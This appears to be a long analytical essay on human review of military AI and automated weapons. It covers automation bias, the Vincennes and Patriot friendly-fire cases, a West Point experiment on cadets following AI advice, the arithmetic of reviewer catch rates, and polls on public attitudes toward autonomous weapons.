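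An operator who accepts a machine's wrong answer is not necessarily showing automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Suppose software identifies 95% of aircraft correctly, an operator working alone identifies 80%, and the operator cannot tell which is right when they disagree. The operator should then follow the software every time, even though one answer in 20 will be wrong. Accepting a wrong answer would be bias if the operator could have found the mistake by looking at the picture but did not look.

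### Why reliable systems make people less watchful

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and the more accurate the machine is, the less often a reviewer finds a mistake. If each check takes two minutes, a careful reviewer finds a mistake about every 20 minutes when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only about every 33 hours, or four working days, when one in 1,000 is wrong. Few people can examine hundreds of correct recommendations in a row as closely as they examined the first.

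*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same problem in air defence. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system and similar weapons for more than 35 years, quotes a general who asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who seldom do a task themselves also lose the skill to do it, so when the machine fails they notice later and take longer to regain control.

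A more reliable machine can be safer overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, 4% of all recommendations are errors that get through. If better software cuts the error rate to 1% and bored reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, 0.9% get through. But the reviewers then contribute very little, and an organisation that describes them as its main safeguard is mistaken, because its safety comes mostly from the software.

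### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents this as a case of people failing to trust a machine that was right. According to the paper, Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

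The official record supports only part of this. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's sensor data was accurate. The airliner was climbing, but shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. The crew also misread its speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. However, Aegis could not identify aircraft types. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that identifying them was still a matter for human judgment.

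The ship's first label for the airliner was "unidentified assumed hostile". A crew member then picked up a military identification signal and announced an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield. The device that read these signals did not follow a moving target automatically, and the operator had initially set its range to the airfield.

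During a gun battle with Iranian boats, the captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on the aircraft. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they reached that conclusion independently. Crowe doubted that the wrong altitude report was decisive, because it came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. He also cleared the crew of blame and held Iran mainly responsible. Those judgments deserve some caution because the military was investigating itself. The sensor data is stronger evidence because it contradicts the crew's account.

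The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. No machine advised the crew that the aircraft was an airliner, so they had no such advice to reject. Under great stress, they misread the correct numbers in front of them in a way that fitted the attack they expected.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

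The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in a war with 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at some point. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 targets that Patriot crews engaged as missiles were friendly aircraft.

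The electronic system that should have identified friendly aircraft also performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

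After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a human check. Units kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, this failed ten days later, when radio interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, ordered the launchers to "ready". Because the software was still in automatic mode, the order made the first available launcher fire. The Patriot missile detected no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

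An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer was in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Hawley has some stake in this account because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

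Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that Patriot and Aegis have very similar modes, from manual identification to automatic firing, but that the two services used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each aircraft. They conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias. This is plausible, although a few incidents 15 years apart cannot show how large the effect is. They also report that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so having a human in the loop was not enough to prevent the mistake.

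### Cadets, civilians and unknown aircraft

Accidents show how checking can fail, but not how often it does. To measure the failure rate, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, whom Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed in 2022 for a nine-country study.

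Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They began with five practice rounds that had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, five easier and five harder, they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the aircraft clearly. After giving a first answer, they received advice and could keep or change their answer.

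The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and the advice was right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In the ninth, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make it impossible to check the answer. Cadets made this mistake in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

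Those totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 such rounds, which is close to 516. Including the rounds with right advice lowers the rate, because nobody could follow wrong advice in them. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. In that analysis, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about twice as high, because about half of the advice was wrong.

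The gap between the groups is statistically significant on both measures. Its size is less certain because the cadets made only 20 such mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

### Why 8.3% does not mean that cadets caught the rest

A catch rate is the share of wrong machine recommendations that human reviewers reject. The cadets' catch rate was lower than the nearly 92% that the results might suggest, because some participants had already given the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. They had no reason to switch, so the experiment did not count them as biased, but their final answers were still wrong and a catch rate has to count them as failures.

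The same problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion, which were almost identical at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. If half the advice was right, the cadets received correct advice from the AI about 258 times in the easier rounds, and the aversion count was 229. They would then have rejected 89% of the good advice, which is hard to believe. The count apparently includes everyone who did not switch answers, even those who had the right answer from the start and agreed with the AI.

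The practice rounds allow a rough correction. Cadets answered 77% of those rounds correctly and civilians 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The estimates below assume that each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as its practice answers, and that exactly half the advice was wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with wrong advice | 258 | 796 |
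| First answer was right | 199 | 414 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| **Final answer was right (catch rate)** | **179 (69%)** | **271 (34%)** |
| Trials with right advice | 258 | 796 |
| Counted as aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Had the right answer already | 199 | 414 |
| **Actually rejected right advice** | **30** | **304** |

On these assumptions, the cadets caught about 69% of the wrong advice and the civilians about 34%. Most of that difference comes from the cadets being better at recognising aircraft, and less from how they responded to the AI.

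The corrected aversion figures are very different from the published ones. When correct advice contradicted their first answer, cadets rejected it about half the time (30 of 59) and civilians about 80% of the time (304 of 382). But these figures depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the first answers. If both groups had been right at first 65% of the time, the rates would be 68% for cadets and 72% for civilians. So the published figures do not show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

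The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the mistakes had much to do with machines, because neither group switched significantly more often after advice from an AI than after the same advice from a human analyst. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made little difference to the civilians.

### Experience with AI, and the limits of the samples

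The civilians came from a much larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it too much, as beginners in many subjects overestimate what they know. They measured each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

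This fits the prediction, but a change of answer can be an improvement, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people became better at spotting bad advice or only that they became more stubborn. Another result favours the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. However, the top of the curve is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

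Participants who did well during practice were less likely to switch after receiving advice, whoever gave it. People with little trust in AI mostly ignored whether the algorithm had completed its testing, while people with more trust followed the tested version more often. When armed forces introduce such software, publishing good test results may therefore do little to persuade the staff who most distrust it.

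Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training contributed to the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, but when the advice was wrong, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who made mistakes. The academy also selects its students. The cadets were all at an American academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. They took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director invited finished the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit.

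Conditions in both studies also differed greatly from those in a command post. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, so they had little time to get bored, and nobody's life depended on the answer. Participants could not make errors of omission, because advice arrived in every round except the controls. About half of the advice was wrong, so the experiments could not test how people respond after a system has been right 1,000 times in a row. Reviewers of a very reliable system might well do worse than these cadets.

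### Training and screen design

The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003. Instructors now use incidents like those in Iraq to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But according to Hawley, the training did not become much longer, and soldiers still move to other jobs before they become proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He attributes this to repetitive drills, which he says make operators "brittle" in the same way as the software, able to handle familiar cases but not strange ones. He would train crews on hard cases that force them to work out when to trust the machine.

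Screen design can also help. Crowe suggested that the Navy look at ways for Aegis to show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators would not have to work it out during a fight. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological tests for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Those changes would make correct data easier to read, but helping people notice incorrect advice is harder. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes research on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make users think before they accept a recommendation. In one simple version, users give their own answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments used this method, so they may understate automation bias in software such as Maven, which shows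 an analyst the machine's label from the start.

Adding an explanation to each recommendation can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage users to verify the output independently.

Warnings also have an uncertain record. American regulators found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, did not keep drivers engaged enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later the regulators opened a new investigation that covered the update, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report.

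### When review makes the results worse

Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 30 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 30%, and also reject 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 925 recommendations they approve, 70, or 7.6%, are wrong, a modest improvement on the 10% there would have been without review.

Suppose the reviewers check each recommendation against the same faulty records the program used, as staff could have done with the outdated entry for the school in Minab. They catch none of the 100 mistakes, because the records contain the same errors. If they still reject 45 correct recommendations for other reasons, they approve 955, of which 100 are wrong.

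| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Review that catches 30% | 855 | 70 | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Review using the same faulty data | 855 | 100 | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The last row is worse than having no review. The number of wrong approvals has not risen, but the reviewers have rejected 45 valid targets. If the commander needs 1,000 targets and asks the program to replace the rejected ones, about one in ten replacements will also be wrong, and the reviewers will not catch those either.

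Review lowers the error rate among approved recommendations only if reviewers reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. If they reject a share *c* of wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and a share *a* of right ones, review multiplies the odds that an approved recommendation is wrong by (1 − *c*) / (1 − *a*), which is less than 1 only when *c* is greater than *a*. Someone who rejected 5% of recommendations at random would have no effect on the error rate, even though the logs would show regular overrides.

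The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is by itself a poor measure of how well they catch mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a rate of 4.5% could come from reviewers who catch 45 mistakes and reject nothing else, or from reviewers who catch none. A very low rate is more informative, because reviewers who reject only 1% of these recommendations catch at most 10 of the 100 mistakes. An organisation can read its override rate from its logs, but to calculate the share of mistakes caught, it has to know which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting some with known answers.

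## Public fear of autonomous weapons and what it changes

Few people outside the armed forces know how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, and many have barely heard that soldiers use AI. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). Far more people have an opinion about "killer robots", the campaigners' name for autonomous weapons. Governments that respond to this opinion usually promise that a human will stay in control.

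### Four different fears

Someone who fears autonomous weapons may think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill, even if it decides well. They may expect the weapon to hit the wrong people, or worry that machines will escape human control altogether. Or they may distrust the government, army or company that owns the weapon. Different things would ease each of these fears.

| Fear | What would ease it | What would not |
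|---|---|---|
| Machines should not decide to kill | A person who really makes the decision | Better accuracy |
| The machine will hit the wrong people | Evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than people do | A reviewer who misses the same mistakes |
| The machine will escape control | A reliable way to stop it | Better aim |
| The owner will misuse it | Legal and political limits on the owner | A machine that always obeys |

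A perfectly obedient weapon would reassure people who fear that autonomous weapons will escape human control. But it should alarm people who distrust their government, because it would carry out an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

Polls rarely separate all four. The research company Ipsos came closest in December 2020, when it surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed the weapons. Ipsos asked these opponents what concerned them most. Two-thirds said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might suffer technical failures. Opponents with moral objections therefore made up about 41% of everyone polled, and those worried about failures made up 26%. Human Rights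 Watch gives no figures for machines escaping control or for distrust of the owner.

General polls about AI cover those two fears but contain little about weapons. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. If the same is true of weapons, a promise that people will stay in charge may not reassure everyone.

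### Science fiction and the "killer robot" label

Supporters of autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners of using films such as *The Terminator* to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether such films affect people's views in an experiment published in 2018, which they summarise on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's responses.

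Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Asking the film questions first increased opposition only among the most devoted viewers.

The experiment is good evidence that a frightening name does not create the opposition. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films, because nobody was assigned to watch them, and devoted viewers may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The experiment also could not measure how decades of such films have affected everybody, because there is no comparable group of Americans who grew up without them.

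Carpenter concludes that campaigners are channelling an existing concern, although she thinks the label affects media coverage. Films can also give people a way to talk about worries that have other causes. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*.

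### Six military uses in nine countries

In the broadest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Each group is listed from the least to the most automated use.

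The table shows average ratings for three of the uses. The last column shows average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

| Country | Satellite images | Air strike targets | Destroys enemy units by itself | "Machines should never…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
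| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Autonomous lethal force was the least accepted use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The midpoint is 4, since the scale runs from 1 to 7. The paper gives it as 3.5, which would make even the British average count as mild approval. The British average is within the margin of error of 4 (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.75 to 4.03), so it is safer to say that the British were divided. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94, close to the 2.0 that an even spread over all seven points would give.

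These mild ratings are hard to reconcile with the last column, where the same people strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The wording probably explains part of the difference. The lethal item describes a *defence* system, and the "enemy units" it destroys could be drones or missiles. Calling the targets enemies also leaves out the possibility of a mistake. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. Some respondents may also have thought, as Wood argues, that people control such a system by switching it on.

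The averages also exclude some opponents. Respondents could choose "cannot assess", and the share who did ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so the true averages may be somewhat lower, especially in France.

### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes that predict a person's average rating of all six uses. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, with the other attitudes, age, sex and education held constant. Hawkishness, a general willingness to use military force, came second at 0.17. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference (−0.01).

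For the autonomous lethal system, each extra point of principled opposition did go with 0.13 points less support, but belief in AI's benefits had a much larger association, at 0.53. So people who object morally to autonomous weapons do not seem to extend that objection to software that finds targets for air strikes. This is convenient for governments, because such software has been at the centre of the controversies over Gaza and Iran.

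Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.10). Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. Others may regard AI as important, whether its effects are good or bad. The result could also arise because some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. This habit would make support appear to rise with many other answers, including belief in AI's benefits and its risks, and could hide some of the effect of principled opposition.

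Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show that any of these attitudes causes support. Ipsos also finished the fieldwork on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, so the answers provide almost no evidence of how the Iran war affected opinion. The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have far more direct experience of such weapons.

### Why campaign polls find more opposition

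The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has used opinion polls since its early years, partly because the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". If most people find a weapon abhorrent, campaigners can argue that using it would violate the clause, although lawyers disagree about what the clause requires.

In an earlier Ipsos poll for the campaign in December 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons. Majorities opposed them in Russia (59%), the United Kingdom (54%) and the United States (52%), according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). Opposition was below half in India, Israel, Brazil and Japan. In China it had risen by 24 percentage points in less than two years, which suggests that many people had no settled view or that the samples differed.

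Ipsos asked whether people supported or opposed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The question did not mention defence or an enemy. Respondents also had to take a side or say they were unsure, whereas people with mixed feelings in the nine-country survey could choose a 4. Neither result is wrong, since the two surveys asked different questions.

Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, argues that questions about support for autonomous weapons mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general. A pacifist, for example, would oppose both autonomous and piloted drones.

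Polls on related subjects vary just as much. In February 2026, 53% of Americans said AI companies should have the right to keep their technology out of uses such as autonomous weapons, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF. Two months later, in YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026), 62% agreed that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same goes for software. Someone could sensibly agree with both statements, because the one about the Marine doesn't mention machines that choose targets.

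The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked in a single survey question whether the military should adopt safeguards against AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight (*ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline*, 2026). Respondents who cared only about surveillance had no way to say so. The group's press release, *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, presented the poll as support for limits on both. When the group asked only about limits on government surveillance with AI in the same survey, 57% supported them.

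### How people change their minds

Experiments can show what changes public opinion, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different information. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that opposition weakened when autonomous weapons offered a military advantage over the alternatives. He later told The Colgate Maroon-News that moral qualms "go away" when people learn that adversaries already have the technology.

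Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) objects that the experiment told respondents about the weapons' benefits but not about their possible harms or the moral case against them. The criticism is fair, because the experiment shows that people respond to arguments in favour, but not what they would think after hearing both sides. Campaign polls have the opposite weakness, because they describe the weapons' most troubling feature and mention no advantage.

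Later research has also found that rivals affect public support. In 2025 Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% would support it if other nations developed them first. Axios used the headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), although the question was about other nations in general.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, told some of their 2,500 American respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support for the weapons rose in both cases, but support for international limits on AI in war did not change. People can, without contradiction, want their own country to keep up and want an agreement that would make keeping up unnecessary. A government that takes the public's response to a rival's weapons as proof that people have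 given up on a treaty is reading too much into such polls.

Accuracy affects public opinion even more. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents near a village in Nigeria. A commander could use a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone whose computer program chose it. When given no information about mistakes, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. A separate sample of 300 people guessed that the risk of misidentifying the target was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

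When respondents learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the share preferring the autonomous one rose to about 13%, judging from the reported odds ratios. The share was about 61% when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake, and only about 66% when it was much more likely to. So roughly a third still preferred the piloted drone despite the much greater risk to civilians. Some of them may have doubted the figures, but they probably come closest to rejecting autonomous drones on firm moral grounds.

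People's moral objection differs somewhat from the philosophers' argument from dignity. In another sample, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Most people thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for the autonomous drone's mistakes, but telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for it.

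Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, tested the same idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about errors had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, explain why people with moral convictions about autonomous weapons can still change their minds about them. Using two large American surveys, they distinguish the strength of people's moral convictions from whether people care about the weapon itself or its results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who believes killing civilians is deeply wrong may oppose an inaccurate autonomous weapon but insist on an accurate one, without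 changing their principles.

American answers to different questions show how little a single percentage can tell:

| Survey | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2018 | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | 52% opposed |
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing autonomous weapons | 48% opposed, 39% in favour |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same, if other nations do it first | 53% in favour |
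| ITIF, 2026 | Researching or deploying AI-controlled weapons | 49% for research only, 21% for deployment |
| Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2022 | A choice between an autonomous and a piloted drone | 7% preferred the autonomous drone |
| Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2022 | The same, if the piloted drone makes somewhat more mistakes | About 61% preferred the autonomous drone |
| Jungherr and colleagues, 2026 | A defence system that destroys enemy units by itself | Average of 4.31 out of 7 |

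The 7% does not mean that 93% would forbid the autonomous drone. Many of them might accept it if the commander had no other.

### What soldiers think

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a survey of Americans in which military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops. These findings are relevant to the debate over a ban because politicians who oppose one sometimes say that such decisions belong to the military.

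Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that the weapons would keep soldiers out of danger. In a later article for Good Authority, Carpenter writes that American supporters mostly hoped to save American lives and seldom mentioned foreign civilians. Surprisingly, the active-duty personnel in her survey did not share this reasoning. They may have worried about friendly fire, as in the Patriot shootdowns, or thought that killing should remain a soldier's responsibility.

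These results are 13 years old and come from a small part of a general survey. They also don't separate officers, who would order such weapons into action, from other ranks. The West Point experiment is much more recent, but it tested how cadets used a machine's advice, not whether they would approve of a weapon that acts without their input. Soldiers in Ukraine have since seen autonomous drones in use, and their views might be very different. A good survey of officers would ask about specific weapons, since an officer may approve of an automatic gun that stops missiles but not of a drone that hunts for people.

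### What fear has changed in policy

Public fear has probably changed what governments say more than what they build. Campaigners gave diplomats a simple demand, human control, and nearly every government now claims to meet it. In 2018, majorities in the United States, Britain and Russia opposed autonomous weapons, but their governments resisted a ban, and talks in Geneva have not produced a binding treaty.

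The Pentagon's directive dates from November 2012, the same month Human Rights Watch published its first report against killer robots. The campaign can therefore hardly have caused the directive, though it is sometimes taken as a response to public concern. Officials may still have anticipated such fears, or simply wanted weapons that worked, and nobody outside the department can easily tell these motives apart.

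The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a more recent test. In March 2026, nearly half of American voters sided with the company over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), but the Pentagon excluded it anyway. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons. The published directive still contains that requirement, so the memo's practical effect is unclear. Still, neither episode suggests that public opinion was restraining the department.

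One likely reason is that voters seldom have to choose a candidate on this issue. Another is that officials can answer moderate concern with a reassuring sentence. Hegseth told senators in May 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said that AI was not making lethal decisions. His answer responds to the fear of killer robots but does not address how well people check the targets that software recommends. The public knows little about that subject, and respondents in the nine-country survey were fairly relaxed about it.

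### Whether a human in the loop reassures people

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, Daily Sabah reports. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But the question didn't define control, so respondents had to decide for themselves what it meant.

People also want a human involved even when the human might add nothing. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI proved more accurate than people. Of those asked, 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. As with targets, wanting both makes sense only if the doctor corrects more mistakes than the doctor introduces.

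In the drone experiment, respondents explained their preference for the human pilot in similar terms. One wrote that at least a human would be "making the ultimate decision", and trusted a human's decision more than an algorithm's. Most people stopped preferring the pilot once they learned that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes. This suggests that a human reassures them largely because they assume a human will prevent errors, although a substantial minority seem to want one regardless.

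The nine-country survey gives a rough idea of how much this reassurance affects public support. Average support was lower for AI that destroys enemy units by itself than for AI that suggests attacks, with gaps ranging from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. But the two survey items also differed in other ways, and the first did not specify what a human does with the suggestions. Respondents might have imagined an officer studying each suggestion for 20 minutes, rather than the 20 seconds reportedly spent on each name on Lavender's list.

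None of these surveys varied the quality of human review, so they cannot show whether people would accept a human in the loop regardless of what that human does. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same strike to several groups, telling each that an officer approved it, and varying how long the officer had (20 seconds or 20 minutes) and how many of the software's mistakes the officer caught (most or almost none). If public support stayed the same, the mere promise of human review would be enough to reassure people. If support fell sharply when the review was poor, official statements that say only that an officer is involved would be leaving out information that matters to the public.

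## How to test a claim of human control

An outsider such as a court or a parliamentary committee can test a claim of human control only by looking at how the system works on a normal shift.

Several published sets of criteria can help test a claim of human control. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) lists questions for officials who review new weapons. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the Red Cross, divide control into limits on the weapon, limits on its operating environment, and human supervision. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, compared proposals from 2013 to 2021 and arranged their common elements in the order a commander needs them. The commander must first understand the weapon and its surroundings, then decide whether to use it, and then restrict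 how it operates. These steps make the weapon's effects predictable and allow the commander to be held responsible.

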